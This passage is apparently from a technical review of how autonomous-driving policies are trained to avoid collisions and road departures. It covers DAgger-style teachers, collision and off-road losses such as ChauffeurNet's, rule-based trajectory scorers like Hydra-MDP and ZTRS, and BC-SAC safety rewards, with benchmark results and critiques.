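Zhang and colleagues keep the policy close to the recorded drive with a method called CAT-K, for "closest among top-K." At each step, it takes the policy's K most probable movements and executes the one that ends nearest to the recorded position. The training target is the movement, out of all those available, that would bring the car closest to the next recorded position. The car always makes the policy's most probable movement if K is 1, and retraces the recording if K includes every available movement.

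Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a policy for the ego vehicle, choosing among the top 3 of its 16 predicted movements. The collision rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percent and the off-road rate from 0.53 to 0.35 percent. The test used 880 scenarios, so the off-road result is probably based on a handful of cases.

CAT-K requires predicting exactly how each action will move the car, which is difficult when a policy outputs whole trajectories and a separate controller follows them. RoaD drops the corrective target and trains the policy on its own drives, guided toward the recorded ones. At each step, the policy generates 64 candidate trajectories, and the simulator executes the one closest to the recording. If that one is more than 3 meters from the recording on average over the next two seconds, the method blends it into the recorded path over three seconds. The policy can improve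 by copying these drives because they are better than its usual ones.

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested RoaD on 920 difficult scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that renders camera views from reconstructed recordings. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.44 to 0.63 kilometers, and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 5.3 to 2.4 percent. Further training on the human drives, rendered in the same simulator, resulted in only 0.50 kilometers and 4.6 percent, so adapting to simulated images explains less than half of the improvement.

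Guidance was essential. When the policy copied its own unguided drives, the collision rate was 5.8 percent, slightly worse than before training. Removing only the blending step gave a rate of 5.2 percent. A second round of guided driving and training raised the distance between incidents to 0.66 kilometers, but the collision rate went back up to 4.2 percent. The distance still improved because most incidents were road departures, which became less common.

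Garcia-Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the human's path is still good to follow after the policy deviates slightly. But if the human driver crossed an intersection one second before a truck arrived, and the policy gets there a second and a half after the human did, returning to the recorded path would put the car in front of the truck. Guidance also keeps the policy out of the worst states it would reach on its own, so it gets little training in escaping them.

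### Letting the policy drift

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, use the recorded future as the target but let the policy drift away from it. Their network predicts several possible six-second paths for the ego vehicle. Training starts by choosing the path closest to the recording and following it for two seconds. The network then predicts again from the car's new position, and the new prediction is compared with the rest of the human's path. Choosing the closest path at the start makes the target less likely to belong to a different maneuver.

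The title refers to a problem with how training attributes errors. Training adjusts a network by tracing an error back through the calculations that produced it. If the tracing continues through the car's earlier movement, training can reduce a later error by changing the earlier prediction so that the car lands in an easier state. Yadav and colleagues call this regretting a mistake instead of learning to recover from it. They stop the tracing there, so that each prediction has to improve from the state the car is in. Without this change, a network had more collisions when it replanned at intervals other than the one used in training.

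When the network made a new prediction every half second, the method reduced collisions by 17 to 35 percent and road departures by 10 to 67 percent on three datasets, compared with ordinary training. It made little difference when the network predicted only once per six-second drive, as one would expect if the method helps by correcting accumulated errors. Yadav and colleagues also found fewer sudden changes in acceleration than with ordinary training, although a target on the original path could have caused abrupt swerves. However, the drives lasted only six seconds and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so the results don't show that the targets remain safe after a long drift or when other drivers react.

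### Teachers that can answer from any state

A program can compute what the car should do in each state, as SimScale's planner-based pseudo-expert does for displaced cars. A *privileged teacher* is a program of this kind that receives information the policy lacks, such as an exact map and the position of every vehicle. It can label millions of states, including dangerous ones.

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) trains its teacher by reinforcement learning in a simulator that represents the road as lines and vehicles as boxes. The simulator doesn't need to render camera images, so the teacher can practice on a very large scale. The reward increases with progress along the route and decreases by a fixed amount for each step spent in a collision or off the road. The drive continues after a penalty, so the teacher also learns to get out of these states.

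The student, an existing camera-based policy, drives in AlpaSim without guidance. At each state the student reaches, the method copies all vehicles' positions into the teacher's simulator and lets the teacher drive from there. The teacher's path becomes the student's target. In a separate test in which the student also received lines and boxes, it needed about 6,800 practice drives to reach 95 percent of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

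Da Col and colleagues tried the method on LTFv6, a relative of the LTF policy used with SimScale, and on VaVAM, which builds on a video-generation model. The table shows results on 441 test scenes. A scene scores zero if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 meters from the human's path. Otherwise the score depends on how much of the route the policy covers, with full marks at 80 percent.

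| Further training | LTFv6: scene score | LTFv6: at-fault collisions (%) | VaVAM: scene score | VaVAM: at-fault collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Copying the human drives | 12.8 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 12.8 |
| Blending back to the recording | 32.9 | 17.1 | 30.7 | 11.0 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4 | 37.1 | 13.5 |

OPTED has the best scene scores, but LTFv6's collision rate more than doubled. Da Col and colleagues attribute this to each test drive ending at the first failure. The original policy often left the road before it had much chance to hit anything, and the distance driven per collision is about the same before and after. By this explanation, LTFv6 got better at staying on the road but not at avoiding other vehicles. Most of VaVAM's gain came from adapting to the simulator, since copying human drives rendered there already raised its score to 25.2.

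These policies produce a single plan, so RoaD's method of choosing among candidates doesn't apply, and the third row of the table uses only its blending step. Da Col and colleagues say such hand-built recovery targets often show "sub-optimal or unsafe behavior." That is plausible, since a blend of two safe paths can pass through an obstacle between them, but their results don't show that the teacher's targets are safer. Blending led to fewer collisions per scene for both policies, and LTFv6 drove nearly the same distance per collision or road departure with either method, 0.42 kilometers with blending and 0.43 with OPTED.

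The teacher is also far from perfect, with a scene score of 64.8. A higher-scoring teacher isn't necessarily a better one. In the tests without cameras, two teachers with a memory of earlier states outscored the one that Da Col and colleagues chose, but their students drove only 56 and 66 percent as far between infractions as the teachers did, compared with 90 percent for the chosen teacher's student. A student that receives only the current situation can't reproduce decisions that depend on a longer history.

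Zhong and colleagues found another weakness in a rule-based teacher. They began with SimLingo, a camera-based policy trained in the CARLA simulator, where collisions accounted for about 80 percent of its failed routes. Near-collisions were much rarer in its training data than in its own driving. When they queried the usual CARLA expert for actions in the moments before SimLingo's crashes, some of those actions still led to a collision. The expert responds to danger by braking along its planned route, which doesn't help if the car can't stop in time.

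RoG-DAgger gives the expert more options by shifting the planned path sideways by increasing amounts and, at junctions, also considering driving through at a quarter or half of the current speed. It simulates each plan over a short horizon and discards those that collide or leave the permitted lanes. If none remain, the label is full braking, so these examples can include unavoidable crashes, unlike SimScale's filtered data.

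The expert also has to take over late enough for the policy to reach the dangerous states it needs to learn from, but early enough to prevent a collision. In RoG-DAgger, the expert takes over only when braking alone would no longer prevent the collision but another plan still would. In separate runs, RoG-DAgger lets the policy fail and then labels the states that came before the failure.

After this training, the share of routes completed successfully on the Bench2Drive benchmark rose from 67.3 to 73.3 percent, and the driving score rose from 85.1 to 90.1. On routes about ten times as long, where errors have more time to accumulate, the driving score rose from 22 to 45. Leaving out the labels for the moments before takeover lowered the success rate by 5.6 percentage points, so examples of preventing a crash improved performance beyond what examples of recovery achieved alone. Zhong and colleagues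 note that other road users don't react in their short simulations, so a plan that passes the check may still fail.

### Penalties where there is no trustworthy target

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 whose teacher sometimes gives no correction. The system builds on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that can keep its lane and follow a car but can't turn at intersections. The teacher draws a smooth curve from the car's current position back to the route, using the shortest of three durations (2, 2.5 or 3 seconds) that keeps the sideways acceleration within 4 meters per second squared.

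For example, suppose the car is 1.2 meters too far out on a bend with a radius of 40 meters and is traveling at 10 meters per second. The bend requires a lateral acceleration of 2.5 meters per second squared. If the car is already parallel to the route, a standard smooth return in 2 seconds adds as much as 1.7, which exceeds the limit. A return in 2.5 seconds adds at most 1.1, which stays within the limit, so the teacher uses the slower return.

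The teacher gives no target if even the 3-second curve is too sharp, if the car is more than 5 meters or 60 degrees off the route, or if the curve would pass an obstacle more closely than the human driver did. In these states, penalties alone train the policy. A penalty applies when the car's outline comes within 0.3 meters of a road edge or of another road user in its path, and it grows as the gap shrinks. It can only push the planned path sideways, so the policy can't reduce it by slowing down. The released version uses only penalties for whole rounds of driving, 41,000 samples in all, compared with 273,000 that have a target.

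On 433 test scenes, the average score rose from 0.77 after training on recorded drives to 0.91 after training on the policy's own states. Most of this gain came from the samples with a teacher target, and removing them from the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Removing the penalty-only samples made no measurable difference, but they raised the score by 0.111 in an earlier version that Gao and colleagues trained without any teacher targets. Penalties can therefore substitute for a teacher but add little when there is one.

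Random perturbations remained useful too. Removing them from the final training worsened the result by 0.063, even though the data still included all of the policy's own states. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because perturbations surround every recorded moment, while the policy's drives cover only the places that earlier versions reached. They haven't tested this explanation.

The system did not learn to brake. None of the teacher's targets slow the car down, and the policy caused front collisions in 15 of the 433 scenes both before and after training on its own states. A hand-written rule keeps the car a safe distance from the one ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed this rule, along with two minor ones that had little effect, the number of scenes with front collisions rose to 76.

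### Where the teacher's idea of danger comes from

These methods supply the missing actions, but they don't teach the student how bad a crash is. Developers build that into the teacher, through the size of OPTED's collision penalty, RoG-DAgger's rule against any plan that collides, or Lao Siji's 0.3 meters. If a developer made OPTED's collision penalty ten times larger, the teacher would probably wait for bigger gaps in traffic, and the student would learn to do the same from the teacher's new paths, without receiving the penalty itself.

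Students that copy the teacher also miss some of its information about danger. OPTED trains its camera-based students on the distance between their predicted path and the teacher's, so a half-meter error toward a cyclist counts the same as one toward an empty lane.

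## Training losses for collisions and leaving the road

Developers can penalize an error toward a cyclist more than an error toward an empty lane by changing the *loss*, the number that training adjusts a network to reduce. A *collision loss* rises when the predicted outline of the ego vehicle overlaps another object, and an *off-road loss* rises when the outline overlaps ground where a car shouldn't drive. These losses require a map and the positions of other road users, but no correct action for the network to copy. Waymo describes the losses in ChauffeurNet as a way to "leverage domain knowledge," meaning what engineers know about driving that the recordings don't show.

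### The collision and off-road formulas

ChauffeurNet's top-down map is a grid of 400 by 400 pixels, each 0.2 meters on a side. For ten future moments, 0.2 seconds apart, the network predicts the car's outline by giving every pixel a probability that the car will cover it. At each moment k, Bansal and colleagues calculate

collision loss = (1/WH) Σ Bₖ(x, y) · Objₖ(x, y)

off-road loss = (1/WH) Σ Bₖ(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y)).

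W and H are the grid's width and height in pixels, so WH is 160,000, and Σ sums over all pixels (x, y). Bₖ is the predicted probability that the ego vehicle covers the pixel at moment k. Objₖ is 1 if another road user covered the pixel at that moment in the recording, and 0 otherwise. Road is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, so 1 − Road marks the ground to avoid. Training adds up the losses for the ten moments.

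A similar *geometry loss* penalizes any part of the car's outline that falls outside the strip the car would cover by following the target path. This loss doesn't depend on the car's speed along the path.

### Why the losses need perturbed examples

In a recording without crashes, the ego vehicle never overlaps another road user. Once a network predicts outlines close to the recorded ones, B is near zero wherever Obj is 1, so the collision loss is near zero too.

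The corrections also shrink as the network learns to keep clear of other objects. The network calculates each probability B from a raw score with an S-shaped function called the sigmoid. For a pixel inside another object, the loss changes with that score at a rate proportional to B(1 − B). This is 0.25 when B is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when B is 0.01, so the correction becomes about 25 times weaker. Bansal and colleagues therefore expect the loss to work only in the early rounds of training if every example is a recorded drive.

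Perturbed examples solve this problem because some of their target paths run into vehicles or over curbs. As the network learns to predict those paths, B rises inside the obstacle, and the losses keep correcting the network throughout training. The reasoning is sound, but the experiments don't include a network trained with the losses and without perturbed examples, so they don't show how much the losses achieve alone.

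### How the formula ranks collisions

The collision loss measures the area of overlap without accounting for how much harm a crash would do. The following comparison is a calculation from the formula, not a finding of the paper. It assumes the network is certain of the car's outline, so B is 1 inside it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.8 meters long and scrapes another car, overlapping it by 0.4 meters along its whole length. The overlap is 2 pixels wide and 24 long, or 48 pixels, and the loss at that moment is 48/160,000, or 0.0003. A pedestrian who occupies a 0.6-meter square covers 3 by 3 pixels. If the car hits the pedestrian squarely, the loss is 9/160,000, or about 0.00006, which is about a fifth of the loss for the scrape.

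The formula also gives a lower penalty for a faster impact. At 10 meters per second, the car moves 2 meters between predicted positions, so it accumulates about 22 pixels of overlap while passing over the pedestrian, compared with about 43 at 5 meters per second.

A developer could correct the ranking by giving the pixels that pedestrians cover a larger weight, but would have to choose that weight. The published formula penalizes overlaps but does not sensibly measure how bad each one is.

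### The conflict with imitation

When a perturbed path runs into a parked van, predicting the collision lowers the imitation loss but raises the collision loss. For one pixel where the target outline overlaps the van, the imitation loss on the outline is −log B and the collision loss is B, both divided by WH. The table shows their sum without the division by WH.

| Predicted probability B | Total with full imitation weight | Total with half imitation weight |
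|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the imitation loss at full weight, the total loss is lowest when the network predicts with certainty that the car will overlap the van, even though the collision loss raises that total. With the imitation loss at half weight, the best prediction is an overlap probability of 0.5. ChauffeurNet also has imitation losses for position, heading and speed, which further push the network to follow the target.

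Bansal and colleagues' remedy is *imitation dropout*. For each training example, they randomly set the weight on all the imitation losses to either 0 or 1, and always keep the other losses. When the weight is 0, the network isn't penalized for departing from the demonstrated timing or speed, and it can reduce its loss by keeping clear of the van. They can't drop the imitation losses from every example, because the collision, off-road and geometry losses are all zero if the network predicts that the car covers no pixels.

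Dropout removes only part of the conflict because the geometry loss still applies. In the scraping example, if the target path itself causes the scrape, moving 0.4 meters aside removes 48 pixels of collision but puts 48 pixels outside the target strip. The changes in the two losses cancel, so moving aside brings no benefit. Stopping before the obstacle avoids both losses.

Dropping the imitation loss with probability one half gives it the same average weight as a constant weight of 0.5. Because the average objective is identical, any difference between the resulting drivers must come from how training proceeds or from chance.

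### Tests of five versions

Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of ChauffeurNet, labeled M0 to M4, and drove them in closed-loop simulation. All five handled simple tests of stop signs, red lights and lane following. The table shows two harder tests, each with 20 scenarios.

| Version | Training | Collided with parked car | Recovered after starting off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation of recorded drives | About half | 0% |
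| M1 | M0 plus perturbed examples | About half | 50% |
| M2 | M1 plus the added losses, with full imitation weight | About half | 50% |
| M3 | M2 with half imitation weight | About half | 100% |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 10% | 100% |

Adding the losses at full imitation weight did not reduce parked-car collisions or improve recovery. This may be because imitation still dominates at that weight, as in the calculation for the overlapping pixel. When the imitation weight was halved, the network recovered every time, but only imitation dropout substantially reduced the collisions.

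The test was small, so its evidence for dropout is only suggestive. If "about half" means 10 of 20, a gap as large as 10 versus 2 would arise by chance about 1.4 percent of the time in independent trials. But the 20 scenarios combine only four locations with five starting speeds, so they aren't independent, and each row appears to come from one trained network. The 10 percent figure also isn't an absolute measure of skill, because the highest starting speeds may leave no time to steer around the car.

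In a test with a slow car ahead, a different version, M3, did best. Some versions braked to a standstill and stayed there, and most collided when the difference in speed was greatest. M4 twice tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. It had been trained with an off-road loss throughout, so the loss made leaving the road less likely but did not rule it out.

Other failures were mostly unrelated to the losses. ChauffeurNet's grid extends only 64 meters ahead and 40 to each side, which limited its ability to merge at junctions and turn from high-speed roads. The model occasionally got stuck while edging around obstacles at low speed, or planned a turn too wide to complete. Waymo ran M4 in a minivan on a private test track, where it handled curves, stop signs and turns.

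The paper's abstract reports 30 million training examples, but its account of the experiments reports about 26 million for the same 60 days of driving. The smaller figure is equivalent to five examples per second, which matches the network's time step of 0.2 seconds.

### Closer imitation and worse driving

M4 was the better driver overall, but it scored worse than M0 in an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples because its predicted positions were further from the human's. M0 was trained only to match the human, while M4's training sacrificed some of that accuracy to avoid collisions. The test measures this loss of accuracy, but ordinary recordings contain almost no situations where M4's collision avoidance would help.

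Newer systems show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found that training longer on recorded drives gave Lao Siji the smallest open-loop error among comparable versions but also the largest increase in at-fault failures. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a network trained to copy control commands had the lowest error on recorded data but a significantly worse closed-loop driving score. Removing recovery examples from the full system's training made no detectable difference offline and lowered the closed-loop score, though not by a statistically significant amount. *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that a planner trained by imitation stayed close to expert paths but still frequently collided or left the drivable area.

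A developer who chose between versions by how closely they matched human paths would therefore tend to reject the added losses, even when those losses improve safety.

### Applying the losses to the planned path

In ChauffeurNet, the losses affect the car's movements only indirectly. The car follows a series of predicted positions, but the losses apply to a separate output, the car's predicted outline. Correcting the outline also changes the positions, because the same parts of the network help produce both and because the network uses the predicted outline as an input for the next step.

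In *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a system, built at the Chinese technology company Baidu, that draws the car's outline directly from its planned positions. Because the drawing step is differentiable, training can calculate how moving each position would change the loss and shift the path accordingly. The system has losses for hitting obstacles, leaving the road, leaving the planned route and entering an area closed by a red light. Zhou and colleagues also used imitation dropout.

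The planner passed 11 of 70 simulated scenarios (15.7 percent) when trained by imitation alone and 38 (54.3 percent) when trained with the added losses. Collisions and road departures both became less common. However, the second version was also trained on 400,000 perturbed frames in addition to about 250,000 recorded ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the losses from that of the extra data.

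In a more controlled comparison, Zhou and colleagues varied the shape of the car's outline. They draw the car as three overlapping blobs whose edges fade out beyond the bodywork, so the obstacle loss begins to rise before contact. Cutting off the blobs at the edge of the car lowered the number of scenarios passed from 39 to 34 and led to more collisions. The difference is small, but it suggests that a loss that rises before contact helps the network learn. The version with the cut-off outline also failed more often to start again after a light turned green.

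The losses and perturbed examples together made the ride much less smooth. Zhou and colleagues' comfort score, which measures how closely the car's turning and changes in acceleration resemble a human's, fell from 0.105 to 0.023. They attribute the drop to the altered data. After they added states from the policy's own driving, the policy passed 49 scenarios. Its most prominent remaining problems included speeding and failing to reach the destination in time. Penalties cover only the failures that developers have thought to include, and neither of these had its own loss. The researchers propose adding one for each.

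### Penalizing small gaps

ChauffeurNet's collision loss is zero whether a path clears a cyclist by 5 centimeters or 5 meters, if the network is certain of the car's outline. Later systems often penalize small gaps directly.

*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) penalizes the planner for leaving a smaller gap than the safety distance a rule requires. The penalty is close to zero when the gap is large enough. Otherwise, it is approximately the square of the ratio between the shortfall and 0.5 meters. If the required distance is 1 meter, the penalty is about 0.25 at a gap of 0.75 meters, 1 at 0.5 meters, and 4 at contact. The planner therefore receives a correction before it hits anything, and a stronger one as the gap closes. A filter based on distance, closing speed and time to collision excludes irrelevant vehicles. Developers still have to choose the required distance and how steeply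 the penalty rises.

Off-road losses have developed in a similar way. An earlier system, VAD, based its penalty on the distance from the vehicle's center to the road boundary, while *SilentWAM* (2026) measures how far each of the car's four corners is outside the drivable area. The difference matters when a car 2 meters wide runs parallel to the road edge with its center half a meter inside, because two of its corners are then half a meter off the road.

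Developers disagree about how heavily to weight such losses against imitation. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) multiplies its collision penalty by only 0.05, to avoid "overpowering the learning of correct trajectories." ChauffeurNet's imitation dropout instead strengthens the penalties' influence by letting them determine the driving in half of the examples. The 2025 system also checks for collisions only one second ahead. At any speed above 12 meters per second (27 miles per hour), a car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs more distance to stop than it would otherwise travel in one second, so the penalty may first apply when braking can no longer prevent the crash.

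Few experiments isolate what these losses contribute. *MOVER* (2026) describes a planner with a loss for insufficient clearance, but the comparison without this loss also removes other components and reports only distance from the human path. The ChauffeurNet results show that this distance can shrink while the driving gets worse.

### Scoring candidate paths with rules

Trajectory scorers don't need perturbed demonstrations to learn about collisions, because some of their candidate paths crash.

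In an influential example from NVIDIA, *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 700,000 four-second trajectories from human driving and grouped them into as many as 8,192 typical paths. For every training scene, a program simulated each path and recorded whether it would cause a collision, leave the drivable area, come too close to another vehicle or drive uncomfortably. The program used the exact positions of surrounding objects, while the network learned to predict the program's labels from camera and lidar data alone. The network also learned to predict how close each path was to the human's.

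The network chooses a path by combining the logarithms of its predicted scores, each multiplied by a weight. Li, Wang and colleagues searched for the best weights and found values between 0.01 and 0.1 for the imitation score, and between 0.1 and 1 for each of the collision and drivable-area scores. The rule-based scores therefore generally influenced the choice of path more than similarity to the human driver did.

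The weights on imitation and collisions can determine whether the car takes the riskier of two paths. Suppose path A has ten times the imitation score of path B, but the network estimates a 90 percent chance of avoiding a collision on A and a 99 percent chance on B. The paths are otherwise equal. With a weight of 0.05 on imitation and 0.5 on collisions, A gains 0.115 from imitation and loses 0.048 on safety, so the car takes A. With weights of 0.01 and 1, A gains 0.023 and loses 0.095, so the car takes B. Both pairs of weights are within the ranges that Li, Wang and colleagues report.

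Their results on NAVSIM use PDMS, a predecessor of EPDMS with fewer terms. "Collision term" and "road term" are the average scores for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying on drivable ground, respectively.

| Training and selection | Collision term | Road term | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Rule labels added | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| Rule labels and tuned weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 85.7 |
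| Rule labels, tuned weights and progress labels | 98.3 | 96.0 | 86.5 |

Tuning the weights improved the score more than adding the rule labels had. Predicting each rule separately also helped, since a network that learned the combined score as a single number reached a PDMS of only 80.2, slightly below imitation alone. A successor, *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), added labels for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans.

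These labels reflect judgments that the benchmark's designers wrote into its rules. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists the collision term's possible values as 0, ½ and 1, and *MORE* (2026) explains that hitting a static object brings the softer penalty. An at-fault scrape against a moving car and a blow to a pedestrian presumably both score zero. This avoids the pixel formula's strange ranking, but only by treating the two crashes as equally bad. EPDMS also waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, to avoid penalizing behavior that was reasonable there.

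### Training without imitation

If rules can label every candidate path, a scorer may not need a human example in each scene. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer called ZTRS on rule scores alone, using the scores of all 16,384 candidate paths in each scene. The shapes of these paths still come from human driving.

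On ordinary NAVSIM scenes, ZTRS scored 85.3 EPDMS, slightly below the 86.2 of a version trained to imitate people. On the benchmark's hard test, it scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for GTRS-Dense, a scorer that also learns from human paths. Human examples seem to be more useful in situations that people often demonstrate than in rare ones.

The choice of rules had a large effect. When Li, Chang and colleagues rewarded only safety, ZTRS scored 98.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions but 63.3 for progress, and 72.0 overall. Adding rewards for progress and comfort raised the overall score to 85.3 but lowered the collision-avoidance score to 97.8. A driver who avoids risk by barely moving isn't useful, so developers have to accept some trade-off, which they set through the weights in the rules.

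Even with labels for many candidate paths, a planner also needs training scenes in which other road users behave dangerously. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tested a planner with a Hydra-type scorer in scenes where other vehicles behaved maliciously. The planner still crashed, which the paper attributes to a lack of similar training scenes. Adding collision scenes to the training data helped it slow down, yield and change lanes.

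### Examples on both sides of the boundary

Under EPDMS, a path that just stays on the road might score 90, while a path a few centimeters away that crosses the edge scores zero.

In their September 2026 study, Li, Zhang and colleagues made examples close to that boundary by pushing the human path either sideways toward the edge of the road or forward toward the vehicle ahead. In each direction, they aimed for one near-miss and three increasingly serious violations.

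The sideways targets depend on how much room the human left. If the human stayed 2 meters inside the edge of the road, the near-miss stays 0.6 meters inside, and the violations go 0.2, 0.5 and 1 meter past the edge. A minimum distance keeps the simulator's smoothing from erasing the violations, and a maximum keeps them from being so large that any scorer would detect them. The forward targets are fixed. The near-miss leaves half a meter between the bumpers, and the violations overlap the other car by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 meter. A search with the simulator finds the smallest change that produces each target.

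Li, Zhang and colleagues trained scorers for the existing planners DiffusionDrive, which proposes 20 paths, and MeanFuser, which proposes eight. They did not change the planners.

| Training examples for the scorer | DiffusionDrive EPDMS | MeanFuser EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's own paths | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| Same, plus random extra paths | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| Same, plus near-misses and graded violations | 90.05 | 90.41 |

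The gains of 0.3 to 0.4 points are small but larger than the variation between three training runs. Random paths produced little gain, so placing examples near the boundary matters more than adding more examples. The new examples slightly reduced progress and lane keeping for both planners.

MeanFuser's safety improved mostly because it left the road less often. The share of scenes in which the scorer picked a path that failed a rule fell from 3.70 to 3.35 percent, a drop of about 42 of 12,146 scenes. Collision failures fell only from 1.70 to 1.65 percent, about six scenes, which is within the variation between runs. DiffusionDrive's collision term improved somewhat more, from 98.39 to 98.56.

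Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, found no benefit from training a scorer on additional failures. Their system, DriveSTA, bends each recorded path in thousands of ways and simulates the results. Of the stored paths from real scenes, 49 percent got a perfect score and 34 percent got zero. Using the best paths as additional targets for the path generator, without changing the scorer's training, raised PDMS by 0.64 points. But when the scorer also trained on stored paths from across the full range of scores, PDMS fell by 0.11.

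The two studies don't necessarily conflict. DriveSTA's scorer already learned from 64 of the planner's own paths per scene, many more than either planner in the September study provided. Its stored failures also covered a wide range of scores rather than targeting the boundary, so they were more like the random paths that added little for Li, Zhang and colleagues. The drop of 0.11 comes from one training run per version and could be due to chance.

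DriveSTA's scorer is still a weak point. With real training data, the best of DriveSTA's 64 initial proposals averaged 99.75 PDMS, while the path it selected averaged 94.76. About 1.9 percent of its selections scored zero, even though a nearly perfect path was usually available.

Rao and colleagues also note that their labels are only as valid as the simulator that produces them. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so the simulator can label a path safe because a car happened to leave a gap for the human driver, or unsafe because a following car doesn't brake.

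## Safety rewards in simulated driving

A policy can crash in simulation as often as training requires. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and shifts toward those that lead to a higher total reward, so developers don't have to supply a correct action for any state. Training includes many crashes from the start because untrained cars act at random and "crash frequently" (*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, 2025).

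A crash penalty arrives at impact, but the mistake that caused the crash often happened a second or two earlier. Many methods therefore train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the total future reward after each action. After training on enough crashes, the critic assigns low values to situations that lead to them, such as approaching a stopped truck at speed. Training then moves the policy away from low-value actions.

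Training a policy in simulation with safety rewards can make up for the lack of crashes and recoveries in driving records. The policy learns through trial and error how to recover, and the reward penalizes failure. But the reward covers only the failures its designers include.

### BC-SAC's combined objective

BC-SAC, which Lu and colleagues developed at Waymo in 2022, adds a reward to behavior cloning. It trains a policy to maximize

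E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

The first part is the expected total reward over the policy's own simulated drives, where R is the reward at time step t. The discount γ, set to 0.92, makes later rewards count less. The second part is the behavior-cloning objective, weighted by λ and averaged over recorded states and actions. The reinforcement learning method, soft actor-critic (SAC), adds a bonus for varied actions. In practice, training alternates between the two parts, with eight reward updates for every imitation update.

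The reward matters most where demonstrations are scarce. The recordings contain many examples of ordinary lane-following, and there both the recordings and the reward guide the policy. They contain few or no examples of a car half a meter from a parked van and pointing at it, so in that situation the policy depends mainly on the reward.

Imitation also lets the reward stay simple, because the policy can learn ordinary driving from people. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) had already trained a timid and an aggressive policy by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to switch between them. Their reward had only a small penalty for each time step and a very large one for a collision. It didn't need a term for smoothness, because the human demonstrations were smooth.

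### Rewards based on distance

BC-SAC's reward is the sum of two terms:

collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0.

Here d is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. The collision reward is 0 when d is at least 1, −0.5 when d is 0.5, and −1 at contact. The off-road reward starts to fall one meter inside the edge, reaches −1 at the edge, and stops falling one meter beyond it, at −2.

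Lu and colleagues compared this graded, or dense, reward with a binary one that gives −1 for a collision or road departure and 0 otherwise. The dense reward led to fewer failures. Like the training losses that penalize small gaps, it corrects the policy before contact, whereas under a binary reward the policy has to crash to learn that small gaps are dangerous.

The formulas also have some odd results. A car one meter off the road loses twice as much reward per step as a car touching another vehicle, and the penalty for a collision doesn't depend on impact speed. A car 2 meters wide that drives exactly midway between parked cars 3.5 meters apart has 0.75 meters on each side, so it loses 0.25 at every step. If it stops before the gap, it loses no reward. A car standing still in a clear lane gets 0, the highest possible reward.

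The choice of discount is also a judgment about how much future crashes should count. If the policy acts 15 times per second, the rate at which Waymo sampled the recordings, a crash one second away counts 29 percent as much as an immediate one, and a crash three seconds away about 2 percent as much. The reward therefore does little to train the policy to slow down early for a distant hazard, and any such caution has to come mostly from imitation.

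### Results on hard scenarios

The recordings covered over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find difficult segments, Lu and colleagues used a classifier that predicts whether a Waymo planner would have a collision or near-miss when the segment is re-simulated. People labeled about 86,000 examples to train the classifier, 5,600 of them positive. Choosing training scenes this way therefore adds human knowledge about danger that is separate from the reward.

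The simulations used log replay. A run counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with behavior cloning, SAC alone and MGAIL, a closed-loop imitation method that trains the policy to make its simulated drives resemble human ones. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10 percent of segments, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance driven relative to human |
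|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1 percent of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than closed-loop imitation and 40 percent less often than a method trained on reward alone. In about 1,200 test scenarios, BC-SAC failed roughly 31 times, compared with 51 and 52 times for the other two. The "all scenarios" column comes from a separate set of recordings, which may be why some methods did worse there than on the hardest 10 percent.

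Across all scenarios, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, although the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. When the methods trained on all the data, the gap was wider, with failure rates of 2.48 percent for closed-loop imitation and 3.35 percent for BC-SAC. Where good demonstrations are common, as in ordinary driving, the reward seems to add little safety and may reduce it.

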